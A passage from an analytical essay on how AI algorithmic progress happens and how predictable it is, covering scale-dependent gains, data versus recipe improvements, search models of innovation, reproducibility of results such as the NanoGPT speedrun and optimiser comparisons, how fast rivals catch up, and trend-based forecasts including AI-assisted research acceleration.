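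Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that mixture-of-experts may be a third large step. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that it doubles efficiency at every scale. Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both the gain keeps growing with scale. The two estimates disagree, but if either is roughly right, mixture-of-experts belongs with the changes that help more at larger scale.

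Better data is a rival explanation. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so their experiments couldn't detect improvements in data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, thinks both explanations are partly right. He notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than gains from scale.

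Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on different combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Over the period, better data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0, while better recipes gave only 3.7.

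Again the gains didn't multiply: their product would be about 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or roughly 15-fold over six years. They call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because their effects on benchmark scores roughly add up, but that doesn't mean the gains multiply in compute. The results also depend on the chosen benchmarks. The Pile, one of the newer collections, did much worse than its predecessor on these tests, probably because its scientific papers, computer code and legal texts don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions.

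The two experiments cover different advances. Patel and Han start in 2019, after the switch to Transformers, so they couldn't have measured its contribution. They warn that careful filtering may help large models less than small ones, and that recipes may matter more at larger scale. I think one architectural change accounts for a large part of the progress since 2012, while many smaller improvements, especially in data, account for much of the progress since 2019. Neither study covers reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that early reasoning models improved about as much as they would have with ten times the pre-training compute, which would be another large step.

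### The same average progress with different risks

To see why the size of the steps matters, suppose that researchers in two fields each expect to double the efficiency of their methods five times in five years, a 32-fold gain. In one field they expect 100 small discoveries, each worth 0.05 doublings, or about 3.5%. In the other they expect a single discovery worth all five. Suppose also that discoveries arrive independently and at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. If *m* is the expected number of discoveries and *s* the size of each, then

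expected progress = *m* × *s*

standard deviation = √*m* × *s*

chance of no discovery at all = e⁻ᵐ

| | Many small steps | One large step |
|---|---|---|
| Expected discoveries, *m* | 100 | 1 |
| Doublings per discovery, *s* | 0.05 | 5 |
| Expected doublings | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 5 |
| Chance of no progress | practically zero | 37% |

A forecaster can be fairly confident that progress in the first field will be between four and six doublings. The second field has a 37% chance of no doublings, a 37% chance of exactly five, and a 26% chance of ten or more, which means at least a 1,024-fold gain. The average is little help in planning for the second field, because no progress is as likely as exactly five doublings.

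AI seems to lie somewhere in between. Suppose we expect a field to get five doublings, 12% of them from small steps and 88% from one large discovery, as in Gundlach's reconstruction. There would still be a 37% chance that no large discovery came, leaving only about 0.6 doublings, a gain of roughly 50%. This probably overstates the risk, because the 12% leaves out many of the smaller improvements in data. Nobody knows the true rate of large discoveries either. Two in 11 years would be compatible with a long-run average of about 0.2 to 7 per 11 years.

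The Poisson model also assumes that each discovery delivers its whole benefit at once, but the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Gundlach estimates that the modern Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 compute levels and, without mixture-of-experts, would be about 1,700 times as efficient at 2023 levels. That is roughly six doublings at the start and more than four over the next six years. Nobody could have predicted the initial gain by extending the LSTM's curve, but a researcher who had measured both slopes in 2018 could have predicted much of the later gain, provided that compute kept growing and the slopes held.

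### How blind search can produce a smooth trend

Steady progress doesn't necessarily mean that researchers understand what they are doing. By the 1980s, manufacturers had known for decades that the cost of making something tends to fall by a fairly constant percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. In *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986), the economist John Muth explained this pattern with a model of a firm that tries production methods at random and adopts one only if it is cheaper than the method it already uses.

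In the simplest version, each method has a cost between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. For AI, the cost could stand for the compute needed to reach a certain loss. The chance that one random method costs more than *x* is 1 − *x*, so the chance that all of *n* methods do is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Adding this up over all values of *x* from 0 to 1 gives the average cost of the best method found:

average lowest cost = 1 / (*n* + 1)

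The average is 0.1 after 9 trials, 0.01 after 99 and 0.001 after 999. On logarithmic scales, the curve soon becomes almost a straight line, much like a scaling law for the reducible loss, although the firm has learned nothing about why any method works.

A single search is more uneven than the average of many searches. The 500th method has only a 1/500 chance of being the cheapest so far, since each of the first 500 is equally likely to be the cheapest. Over 1,000 trials, a firm should expect to find a new best method only seven or eight times, mostly early on. After that many trials, the standard deviation of the lowest cost is about as large as its average. Progress is smoother when many such searches run side by side. If a product has 100 equally important parts and the firm improves each one separately, the standard deviation of the total cost falls to about 10% of the average. In the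 field with 100 small steps, the standard deviation was also a tenth of the expected progress.

Real parts often depend on each other. James McNerney and three colleagues allowed for this in *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (2011). In their model, the designer picks a part at random, then draws new costs for it and for every part that depends on it. The designer keeps the changes only if the combined cost of these parts falls. If each attempt changes *d* parts together and all costs are again equally likely, then after many attempts

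average cost ∝ 1 / (number of attempts)^(1/*d*)

When *d* is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts. When *d* is 3, it takes eight times as many, because a change that improves one part can make the other two worse.

McNerney and colleagues also found that a design can have bottlenecks if some parts have many more connections than others. A few hard-to-improve parts then make up most of the cost, which may stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. The recurrent part of the LSTM looks rather like such a bottleneck, since researchers had to rebuild most of the network to remove it. Blind search can therefore produce sudden jumps as well as smooth curves, so neither pattern is much evidence of how well researchers understand their methods.

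### Where the search model fits AI

AI builders come close to fitting the model when they test changes on small AI systems and keep the ones that help. But they often borrow a design or start from a diagnosis instead of choosing changes blindly, which should make their search faster than the model predicts. They also mostly try changes close to their current recipe. This is efficient while such changes still bring improvements, but it could keep them from finding a better but very different design.

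The model assumes that a firm knows exactly what each method costs. Small training runs give only an estimate, and a builder who relies on them may drop an idea that would beat the alternatives at larger scale, as Microsoft's code-heavy data mixture did.

Parts of an AI model clearly depend on one another. As evidence, the combined gains in both Gundlach's and Patel and Han's experiments were smaller than the product of the separate gains. The version with several connected parts therefore seems the better fit, but neither experiment measured *d*, and without it that version can't predict how fast AI should improve.

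In Muth's model, a firm always draws from the same set of methods. Forethought argues that AI researchers may not, because each increase in compute can make new improvements worth having and easier to notice. A badly implemented Transformer would look only a little better than an LSTM in a tiny experiment, but obviously better in a large one. If Forethought is right, researchers who keep scaling up compute will keep getting new methods to try. If compute stopped growing, they would be left with a set of methods they had already partly searched, and past progress would be a poor guide to how much remained.

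For costs to fall by the same percentage every year, the number of trials has to grow exponentially. A firm that makes 1,000 trials a year halves its average lowest cost in the second year, but needs two more years to halve it again and another four to halve it a third time. AI companies have greatly increased their spending on experiments, which could have kept progress steady. But tests become more expensive if they have to grow with the final model, and a company with four times the budget can't run any more tests if each one costs four times as much.

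Finally, the simple model lets costs fall to zero, while real methods must have a minimum cost, even if nobody knows what it is. Suppose the minimum is 0.01. The average lowest cost after 9 trials is then 0.109, close to the 0.1 the firm would reach without a minimum. After 999 trials it is 0.011, about 11 times what it would be without a minimum, and no number of further trials can reduce it by more than about 9%.

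## Whether results and advances can be reproduced

Builders take many of their ideas from other people's work. Such an idea helps only if its reported benefit is real and also appears in the builder's own model. When people ask whether a result can be reproduced, they may mean any of four things:

| Task | What the second team starts with | Does the craft view predict trouble? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The original code and data | No |
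| Re-implementing | A written description of the method | Yes, if the description leaves out know-how |
| Transferring | A working method and a new setting | Not especially |
| Matching | Knowledge of what a rival's model can do | Yes, if the rival's skills spread only through personal contact |

If building AI depends heavily on skill that nobody can write down, re-implementing and matching should be hard. Rerunning should still be easy, because a program carries out its steps whether or not anyone understands them. Transfer can fail in any field, since even a well-understood method may be useful in only a few settings.

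### Rerunning the same code

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, shows how well rerunning published code can work. Contestants race to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight GPUs of one type. Whoever beats the record publishes the whole program. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, reran the early records on their own machines and got almost exactly the published times.

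Rerunning code also reproduces its mistakes. For months, the compiled speedrun program silently ignored one of its settings, and every contestant who copied the program inherited the bug until an AI system called Station found it.

Results are much harder to reproduce when chance plays a larger part. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated creature to run. They ran the training ten times with the same program and settings, changing only the random seed, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they looked like the results of two different methods. A team that compared two methods with five runs each could therefore report an improvement where none existed.

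A year later, Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, listed negative replications in several other areas, including language modelling. They suggested that researchers borrow a habit from particle physics and write a new method's performance as

performance = baseline + μ × expected improvement

Researchers would then estimate μ, accounting for everything else that could have affected the result, such as the dataset, the random starting values and the hyperparameters. Forde and Paganini suspected that many papers claiming record results had controlled these factors so loosely that μ could easily be zero.

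That suspicion looks justified for some recent work on mathematical reasoning. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) examined scores on AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A single model's scores varied by as much as 15 points across 20 random seeds, and moving a model to a different computing cluster changed its average score by up to 8 points. Some of the papers that introduced these models had run the test only once, while others had run it as many as 64 times.

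The team then retested published models under identical conditions. Many of them started from the same small model, which DeepSeek had released, and their makers had tried to improve it with reinforcement learning. One family, OpenRS, came with reported gains of 10 to 15%. In the retest, OpenRS2 averaged 31.3% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 7.7, and DeepSeek's original averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8. The standard error of the difference is

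√((7.7² + 4.8²) / 10) = 2.9 points

The measured gain of 2.6 points is smaller than this, so it could easily be luck. Another model, DeepScaleR, averaged 37.0%. By the same calculation, its lead of 8.3 points is more than three standard errors. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR was the only model in this group with robust gains across benchmarks.

This is weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than it may seem. These were small models from early 2025, and DeepSeek's original model had already learned from a much stronger one, which may have left less to gain. Reinforcement learning clearly helped models without this head start, raising one with 7 billion parameters from 64.3% to 79.4% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The retests therefore count against particular published claims, and more runs of the same test would have caught the errors in them.

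### Re-implementing a method from its description

Zhao and colleagues used the speedrun to test whether AI agents could turn a description into a working program. In each of 19 tasks, an agent received the program behind one record and had to reproduce the next one. It could get up to three hints, which were pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English), a description in ordinary prose, and a short paper about the change. Its score was

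share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new record's time)

If people had cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reached 9, it would score 50%.

Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best result with all three hints was 46%, from an agent that ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. But agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with one hint than with none, probably because they attempted complicated changes and broke the program. Errors also built up when the o3-mini agent had to continue from its own code instead of the official record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

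I think the agents' limited programming skill explains the results better than gaps in the descriptions, which a supporter of the craft view could blame. People had checked the hints against the actual changes, and pseudocode specifies a change in some detail. In Mokyr's terms, the agents lacked the competence to carry out the instructions, which doesn't imply that the instructions were incomplete. Zhao and colleagues didn't give human programmers the same hints, so their experiment can't separate the two explanations.

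Human contestants have often made published ideas work. METR sorted the speedrun records by where their main idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, ideas they substantially adapted contributed a further factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented for the speedrun contributed 1.6. Published work therefore accounts for a roughly 20-fold speed-up. But the records don't show how many published ideas contestants tried without success. Much of the know-how also seems to have been passed on as software, so some imports involved hardly any re-implementation. One gained 30% by switching to a newly released library.

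Newer agents have done well on related but different tasks. METR counts four speedrun records that credit an AI system alongside a person. One came from Aster, which cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly by making better use of the GPUs' memory, according to *Aster* (2026). METR found none of the four ideas especially deep, but thought they resembled recent human contributions.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a larger experiment on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The aim was to reach the target loss in as few rounds of training as possible. Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic made about 10,000 training runs, and the best one needed 2,930 rounds, compared with the human record of 2,990. The agents achieved this mainly by combining and tuning published methods. When the company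 required new ideas, the agents produced no improvement.

These agents had access to other contestants' code, and the company's staff intervened about 100 times, so the result isn't directly comparable with Zhao and colleagues' result. Still, the agents had no laboratory experience and could make good use of other people's methods by reading what they had posted. For this kind of work, at least, most of the necessary know-how must be public or quick to rediscover by testing.

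### Finding the same benefit in another setting

A method can work as described and still fail to help another builder. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the Transformer in a single code base. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that did help were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same code base. The team generally kept its settings fixed, which may have disadvantaged some of the changes, but builders also want a published idea to work without weeks of tuning.

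Tuning matters even more when researchers compare optimisers. Several papers had claimed that a new optimiser trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They first tuned every optimiser by changing one setting at a time and keeping changes that clearly lowered the loss, until no change helped. They then measured each speed-up much as Microsoft measures efficiency gains, but in tokens of training text instead of compute.

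The search showed how weak the earlier comparisons were. Many papers had taken AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A paper could therefore have reported a doubling of speed that came entirely from poor settings for AdamW. No alternative was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Muon, which adjusts a whole table of weights together instead of one weight at a time, was among the best. But at 1.2 billion parameters it was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and a scaling law fitted to the results predicted that it would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion.

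Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The researchers tuned each optimiser on a small model and then used theory to adjust the settings for larger ones. They used a version of muP for the learning rate and made weight decay, a setting that gradually shrinks the weights, proportional to 1/width. With these rules, Muon stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With unadjusted settings, the advantage quickly disappeared. With a rule that works well for AdamW, Muon's speed-up fell below 1.1 for the largest model.

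That last result may explain why Wen and colleagues saw the advantage shrink. They had also adjusted the settings for larger models, using formulas fitted to their smaller runs, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked the formulas with a full search only for AdamW, so their settings for Muon may have been further from the best. However, the two teams also used different training text and processed different amounts of it in each round, and neither trained a model larger than 1.4 billion parameters. Small errors also matter, since Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute.

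Builders of much larger models have adopted Muon. Moonshot AI used a variant of Muon to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. This shows that the method works at that scale, but it doesn't show how much compute the method saves. Hugging Face, by contrast, had gone back to AdamW for a model with only 3 billion parameters.

Without the scaling rules, getting a benefit from Muon in a large model might have looked like a knack that only some teams had. Qiu and colleagues reduced much of that knack to a short table of formulas. Other changes may also fail to transfer because of a missing rule that someone could write down. But some changes probably don't help in other settings, and small-scale rankings can reverse in larger models for other reasons.

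AI agents make similar mistakes. Prime Intellect noticed that when its agents tried a new optimiser, they often adjusted the settings specific to it without first retuning basic ones such as the learning rate. They then abandoned methods that may have deserved a longer trial. A new method can thus look too good if the old one is poorly tuned, or too bad if it is poorly tuned itself.

### The case that AI is unusually easy to check

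Although many claims have failed, the statistician David Donoho argues in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024) that fields advance unusually fast when researchers share their data, share their code and compete on public tasks with an agreed score. He calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility", because anyone can rerun a result, check it and build on it with little effort. Ben Recht, who with Rahimi had helped to start the debate about alchemy, makes a related argument in *The Mechanics of Frictionless Reproducibility* (2024). His two positions are compatible, because researchers can easily reproduce a result that nobody can explain.

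Donoho and Recht are right about much of the open research. Hochlehnert and colleagues could retest so many models because the makers had released them. Wen and colleagues published their code and the records of their runs, and another university team could follow a similar design and dispute the result within three months. The laser builders whom Collins studied had nothing comparable. The number of failures exposed in AI therefore partly reflects how easy they are to look for.

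But although shared code makes experiments easy to rerun, it doesn't ensure that a benefit will transfer. The leading companies also keep most of their training code and data private, so their claims are much harder to check than a university group's. Donoho's argument best describes AI research done in public.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson explain how the field came to work this way. Until the 1980s, researchers mostly judged progress in AI by peer review and theoretical debate, and funders withdrew after disappointing results. American government agencies then encouraged researchers to compete for numerical scores on fixed datasets. Koch and Peterson, like Nguyen, think that benchmarks partly replaced theory. Researchers could agree that a method had won even if they disagreed about why. Newcomers could also contribute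 quickly because they knew what counted as progress.

Koch and Peterson think the field explored less in exchange for this speed. Researchers who gain recognition for beating a score have more reason to enlarge or adjust the current best method than to spend years on one that starts out worse. The two sociologists connect this to AI's concentration on ever-larger neural networks and to its slow progress on problems the scores don't measure, such as explaining what a model does.

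Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, adds that the cause of a higher score is often unclear, particularly when a team has changed several things at once. Other researchers then can't easily reuse or contradict the finding. He also thinks that publishing standards favour large experiments, which groups without big budgets can't repeat. He would prefer researchers to state an idea, work out what pattern it predicts in a real model, and design a small experiment to look for it. Santurkar and her colleagues did roughly this with batch normalisation.

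His paper argues that these harms exist but does not measure them, and the speedrun is a partial counterexample. Its contestants have built on one another's work 77 times in a row while trying to improve a single score. METR judged that shallow and moderate ideas, such as adopting a new library or adjusting a schedule, produced about 21-fold of the 31-fold speed-up. Improvements can therefore accumulate without much explanation, at least when every contestant starts from the same code. Diaz-Rodriguez's complaint applies better to separate papers that report gains on different models.

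### How quickly rivals match a new capability

Craft knowledge should matter most when a second developer tries to match an entire model. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI said that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model improved when it had more time to think. It didn't publish the details of the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, in January 2025. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 79.2% for a more recent version of o1.

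Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the leading models by about four months. That is far shorter than the decades that outsiders needed to reproduce the Moscow group's sapphire measurements or spent trying to copy French plate glass.

These lags are approximate because they measure the time between releases, and a company may finish a model months before releasing it. They also depend on benchmarks, and a follower's model may improve more on those than in the abilities they are meant to test. Hochlehnert and colleagues found, for instance, that reinforcement learning raised one model's score from 20.7% to 28.0% on the 2024 AIME but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on the 2025 AIME.

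Even an accurate lag of four months would be poor evidence that AI know-how is easy to write down, because developers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's outputs. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested several distilled models, including OpenThinker, which was trained on written solutions from DeepSeek's R1. It solved 30.5% of the AIME 2024 problems, while the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model it started from solved 12.3%. OpenThinker's developers didn't need to know how DeepSeek had trained R1. The study also found distillation more reliable than reinforcement learning for small models, so copying a capability was often easier than repeating the process that had created it.

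In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied training R1's reasoning on them, and outsiders can't easily settle the question. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning, so copying o1's outputs would have been a less direct way to reproduce its method than OpenThinker's use of R1's solutions.

Companies can also hire people who already know how to do something. A researcher who changes employers brings experience she may never have written down, much as the Russian physicist brought his patience to Glasgow. If rivals catch up by hiring, we should expect a short lag even when the knowledge is tacit, so a short lag doesn't show that the knowledge is in the papers.

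Even a vague leak or rumour that a rival has succeeded with reinforcement learning also helps, because researchers then know that the approach can work and that they should keep going after early failures. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave its competitors much of this information. They still had to work out the details, but they could skip many of the alternatives that OpenAI may have tried.

Finally, the published lag is the time the fastest follower took, so it can be short even if most companies would need much longer. Suppose that six companies try to match a new model, that each needs 24 months on average, and that their times are independent and exponentially distributed. The first will then succeed after an average of 24/6 = 4 months. This is only an illustration, because real companies learn from one another and differ in skill and budget.

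### Why rivals catch up even when single findings fail

Companies can match one another's models within months, even though many published improvements fail to hold up, because matching a capability doesn't require any particular finding. DeepSeek had to produce a model that reasoned about as well as o1, and it could use any combination of data, architecture and training that worked. By contrast, someone who replicates a paper has to get the stated benefit from the stated change.

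Builders can also test published findings and discard the ones that fail, which puts them in a better position than a reader who believes every paper. Suppose that a company tests 50 published changes and only 10 help in its own model, each with an efficiency gain of 5%. If the gains multiply, they reduce the compute the company needs by a factor of about 1.6 (1.05¹⁰), even though 80% of the ideas failed. In practice, the combined gain is often smaller, and testing the failed ideas still takes time and compute.

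The size of a gain matters too. Chance can create or hide a gain of 3 points on a test with 30 questions, but it's much less likely to explain the results of OpenThinker2, a later version of OpenThinker. OpenThinker2 averaged 53.0% over ten runs, compared with 12.3% for the general-purpose model, with standard deviations of less than 5 points. Yet it did worse than the earlier version on three other mathematics benchmarks, so even a large, repeatable gain can be narrower than it looks. Rivals usually pursue the big advances, but a typical paper on a new training method claims a small one.

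A much clearer test of whether the know-how is written down would be a company that worked only from published papers, hired nobody from the leading laboratories and trained on none of their models' outputs. If several such companies caught up within a few months, the unwritten part would have to be small or easy to rediscover.

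## What the craft view implies for forecasts

Rivals can often match a new capability within months, but that doesn't help us predict which capability will come next, or when. People who regard AI development as a craft tend to expect one of three things: a sudden leap, a slowdown, or AI failing to speed up its own development. The first two are nearly opposite, so they must depend on something besides the craft view.

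### A leap without warning

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for expecting no warning before AGI arrives. He wrote that key technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists close to the work. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, two years before the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor.

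The title refers to a psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room. 75% of students who sat alone reported it, but most stayed put when others ignored the smoke. A fire alarm makes it socially safe to leave. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no comparable signal for AI, so people who wait for one that everybody accepts will wait too long.

To conclude from the craft view that AI may suddenly become far more capable, we must also assume that a single discovery makes a large difference at once. On this view, researchers find important methods through insight or trial and error, and nobody can tell how close the next one is. But if the next one brings only a 3% improvement, hardly anyone outside the laboratory will notice. Even the Wrights' first flight covered only 120 feet, and aeroplanes took years more to become useful.

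Yudkowsky also chose his examples from technologies that did arrive. One reader of the essay replied that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Herbert Simon, for instance, predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Experts have therefore been wrong in both directions, which is a reason to give wide ranges but not to expect a leap.

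### A slowdown when scaling gives way to research

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, offers some support for the opposite conclusion. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and the years from 2026 another age of research.

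The Decoder (2025) reports that Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements and that progress wouldn't stall, although "something important" would still be missing. He didn't make the argument that progress will slow because companies can't plan insights the way they could plan gains from added compute and data.

The inference assumes that research brings less improvement per year than scaling did. Sutskever's dates place the invention of the Transformer in the previous age of research. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) also describe large gains in 2025 that came mostly without larger training runs, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in less than a year. They conclude that further clever techniques probably remain to be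 found. They may be right, but one year of large gains can't show how many remain.

Budgets provide a better argument for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A company that spends 1% of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without a larger total budget. Once the share reaches 50%, the company can only double it. This could slow progress even if researchers understood their methods perfectly.

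### Judgement that machines can't acquire

The third conclusion has the longest chain of premises:

1. Improving AI takes skilled judgement.
2. People acquire this judgement through experience and can't write all of it down.
3. AI systems are therefore bad at it.
4. AI won't speed up its own development.

Recent evidence supports the claim that AI systems are bad at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score them. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

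But the last step doesn't follow unless judgement takes up nearly all the time, or nothing else can go faster without it. Suppose that judgement takes a share *j* of a researcher's time and that AI makes everything else *k* times as fast. Then

speed-up = 1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)/*k*)

With *j* = 0.3 and *k* = 4, the researcher works 1/(0.3 + 0.175) = 2.1 times as fast, although AI has taken over none of the judgement. Judgement limits her to 1/0.3, or 3.3, times her old pace, however large *k* becomes. The formula leaves out the time experiments spend waiting for chips.

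The most direct evidence on this question is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own capability index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that Anthropic's use of AI in research probably caused most of the current acceleration. Anthropic told METR that AI helped mainly by assisting people, and less by working alone.

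According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI, but outsiders can't check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The size of AI's contribution is therefore still uncertain, but the forecast that it would contribute almost nothing looks much less plausible than it did a year earlier.

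### Trends that hold without a theory

Trends can continue whatever produces them, but all three conclusions treat the way people make progress as a guide to its pace. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 recorded improvements had made training in the NanoGPT speedrun 33 times as fast. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Even so, the record times fell fairly steadily.

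Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well a technology's past costs alone could predict its future costs. They collected records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and dozens of chemicals, and kept the 53 with a clear trend of improvement. For each one, they started from a past year, averaged the previous five annual changes in cost, extended that average forward and compared the forecast with the actual costs. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

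They treated progress as a random walk with drift. Each year a technology improves by its average rate, the drift, plus or minus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so a lucky year leaves the technology ahead for good. If *s* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, *m* the number of past years in the average and *t* the number of years ahead, then

variance of the forecast error = *s*² × (*t* + *t*²/*m*)

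The *t* inside the brackets comes from the *t* independent future shocks, whose variances add. The *t*²/*m* comes from not knowing the true drift. Estimating the drift by averaging *m* noisy years gives a variance of *s*²/*m*, and the same error recurs in each of the *t* forecast years, which multiplies that variance by *t*². The two terms are equal when *t* equals *m*, and the uncertain drift matters more further ahead.

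Suppose an AI measure has risen by three doublings a year for four years, with yearly shocks with a standard deviation of one doubling. Over the next three years we expect nine more doublings, a 512-fold increase. The variance of that forecast is 1 × (3 + 9/4) = 5.25, so its standard deviation is about 2.3 doublings. A range of two standard deviations either side of the forecast runs from about 21-fold to 12,000-fold.

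Even this range is too narrow if we estimated *s* from the same four years, because four numbers give only a rough estimate of their spread. Allowing for that widens the range to about ±7.3 doublings. Farmer and Lafond also found that real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, which they could explain by assuming that good and bad years each tend to come in runs.

The craft view affects the forecast mainly through *s*. In the earlier comparison, *s* would be about 0.2 doublings a year for the field that advances by many small discoveries and 2.2 for the field that depends on a single large one. With the same *m* and *t*, the range would be roughly ±1 doubling for the first field and ±10 for the second. So a forecaster needs to know how large and how frequent the discoveries are, more than whether the discoverers understood them.

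Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of extreme errors beyond what their model allowed for, which counts against frequent leaps. But they also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, improved by about 1.2 doublings a year with an *s* of about 1.2. By that standard, an *s* of 1 is optimistic for something that improves by three doublings a year.

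These results make technology look somewhat more predictable than it is. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide which technologies to drop, but a forecaster at the time couldn't have known that nuclear power, for example, would get more expensive. At long horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than the trend implied. Farmer and Lafond measured the cost of things that mostly stay the same, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity. AI ability has no such unit, so the choice of measure matters more.

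### Two yardsticks for AI progress

METR's time horizon comes closest to a natural unit. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, for which it has measured or estimated how long a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve of this form:

log-odds of success = *b* × (log₂ *H* − log₂ *T*)

Here *T* is the time a person needs for the task, *H* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time (its horizon), and *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as *H*. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can replace a person for five hours.

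*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The trend has become steeper, even though it looks smooth on a logarithmic chart. *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown tenfold a year since. A forecaster who extended the old trend for two years would have predicted a 9-fold increase, while the new rate gives a 100-fold increase.

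A capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability from the same scores, so it can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on the ECI and several other measures sped up at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It warns that the same speed-up may not have occurred on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

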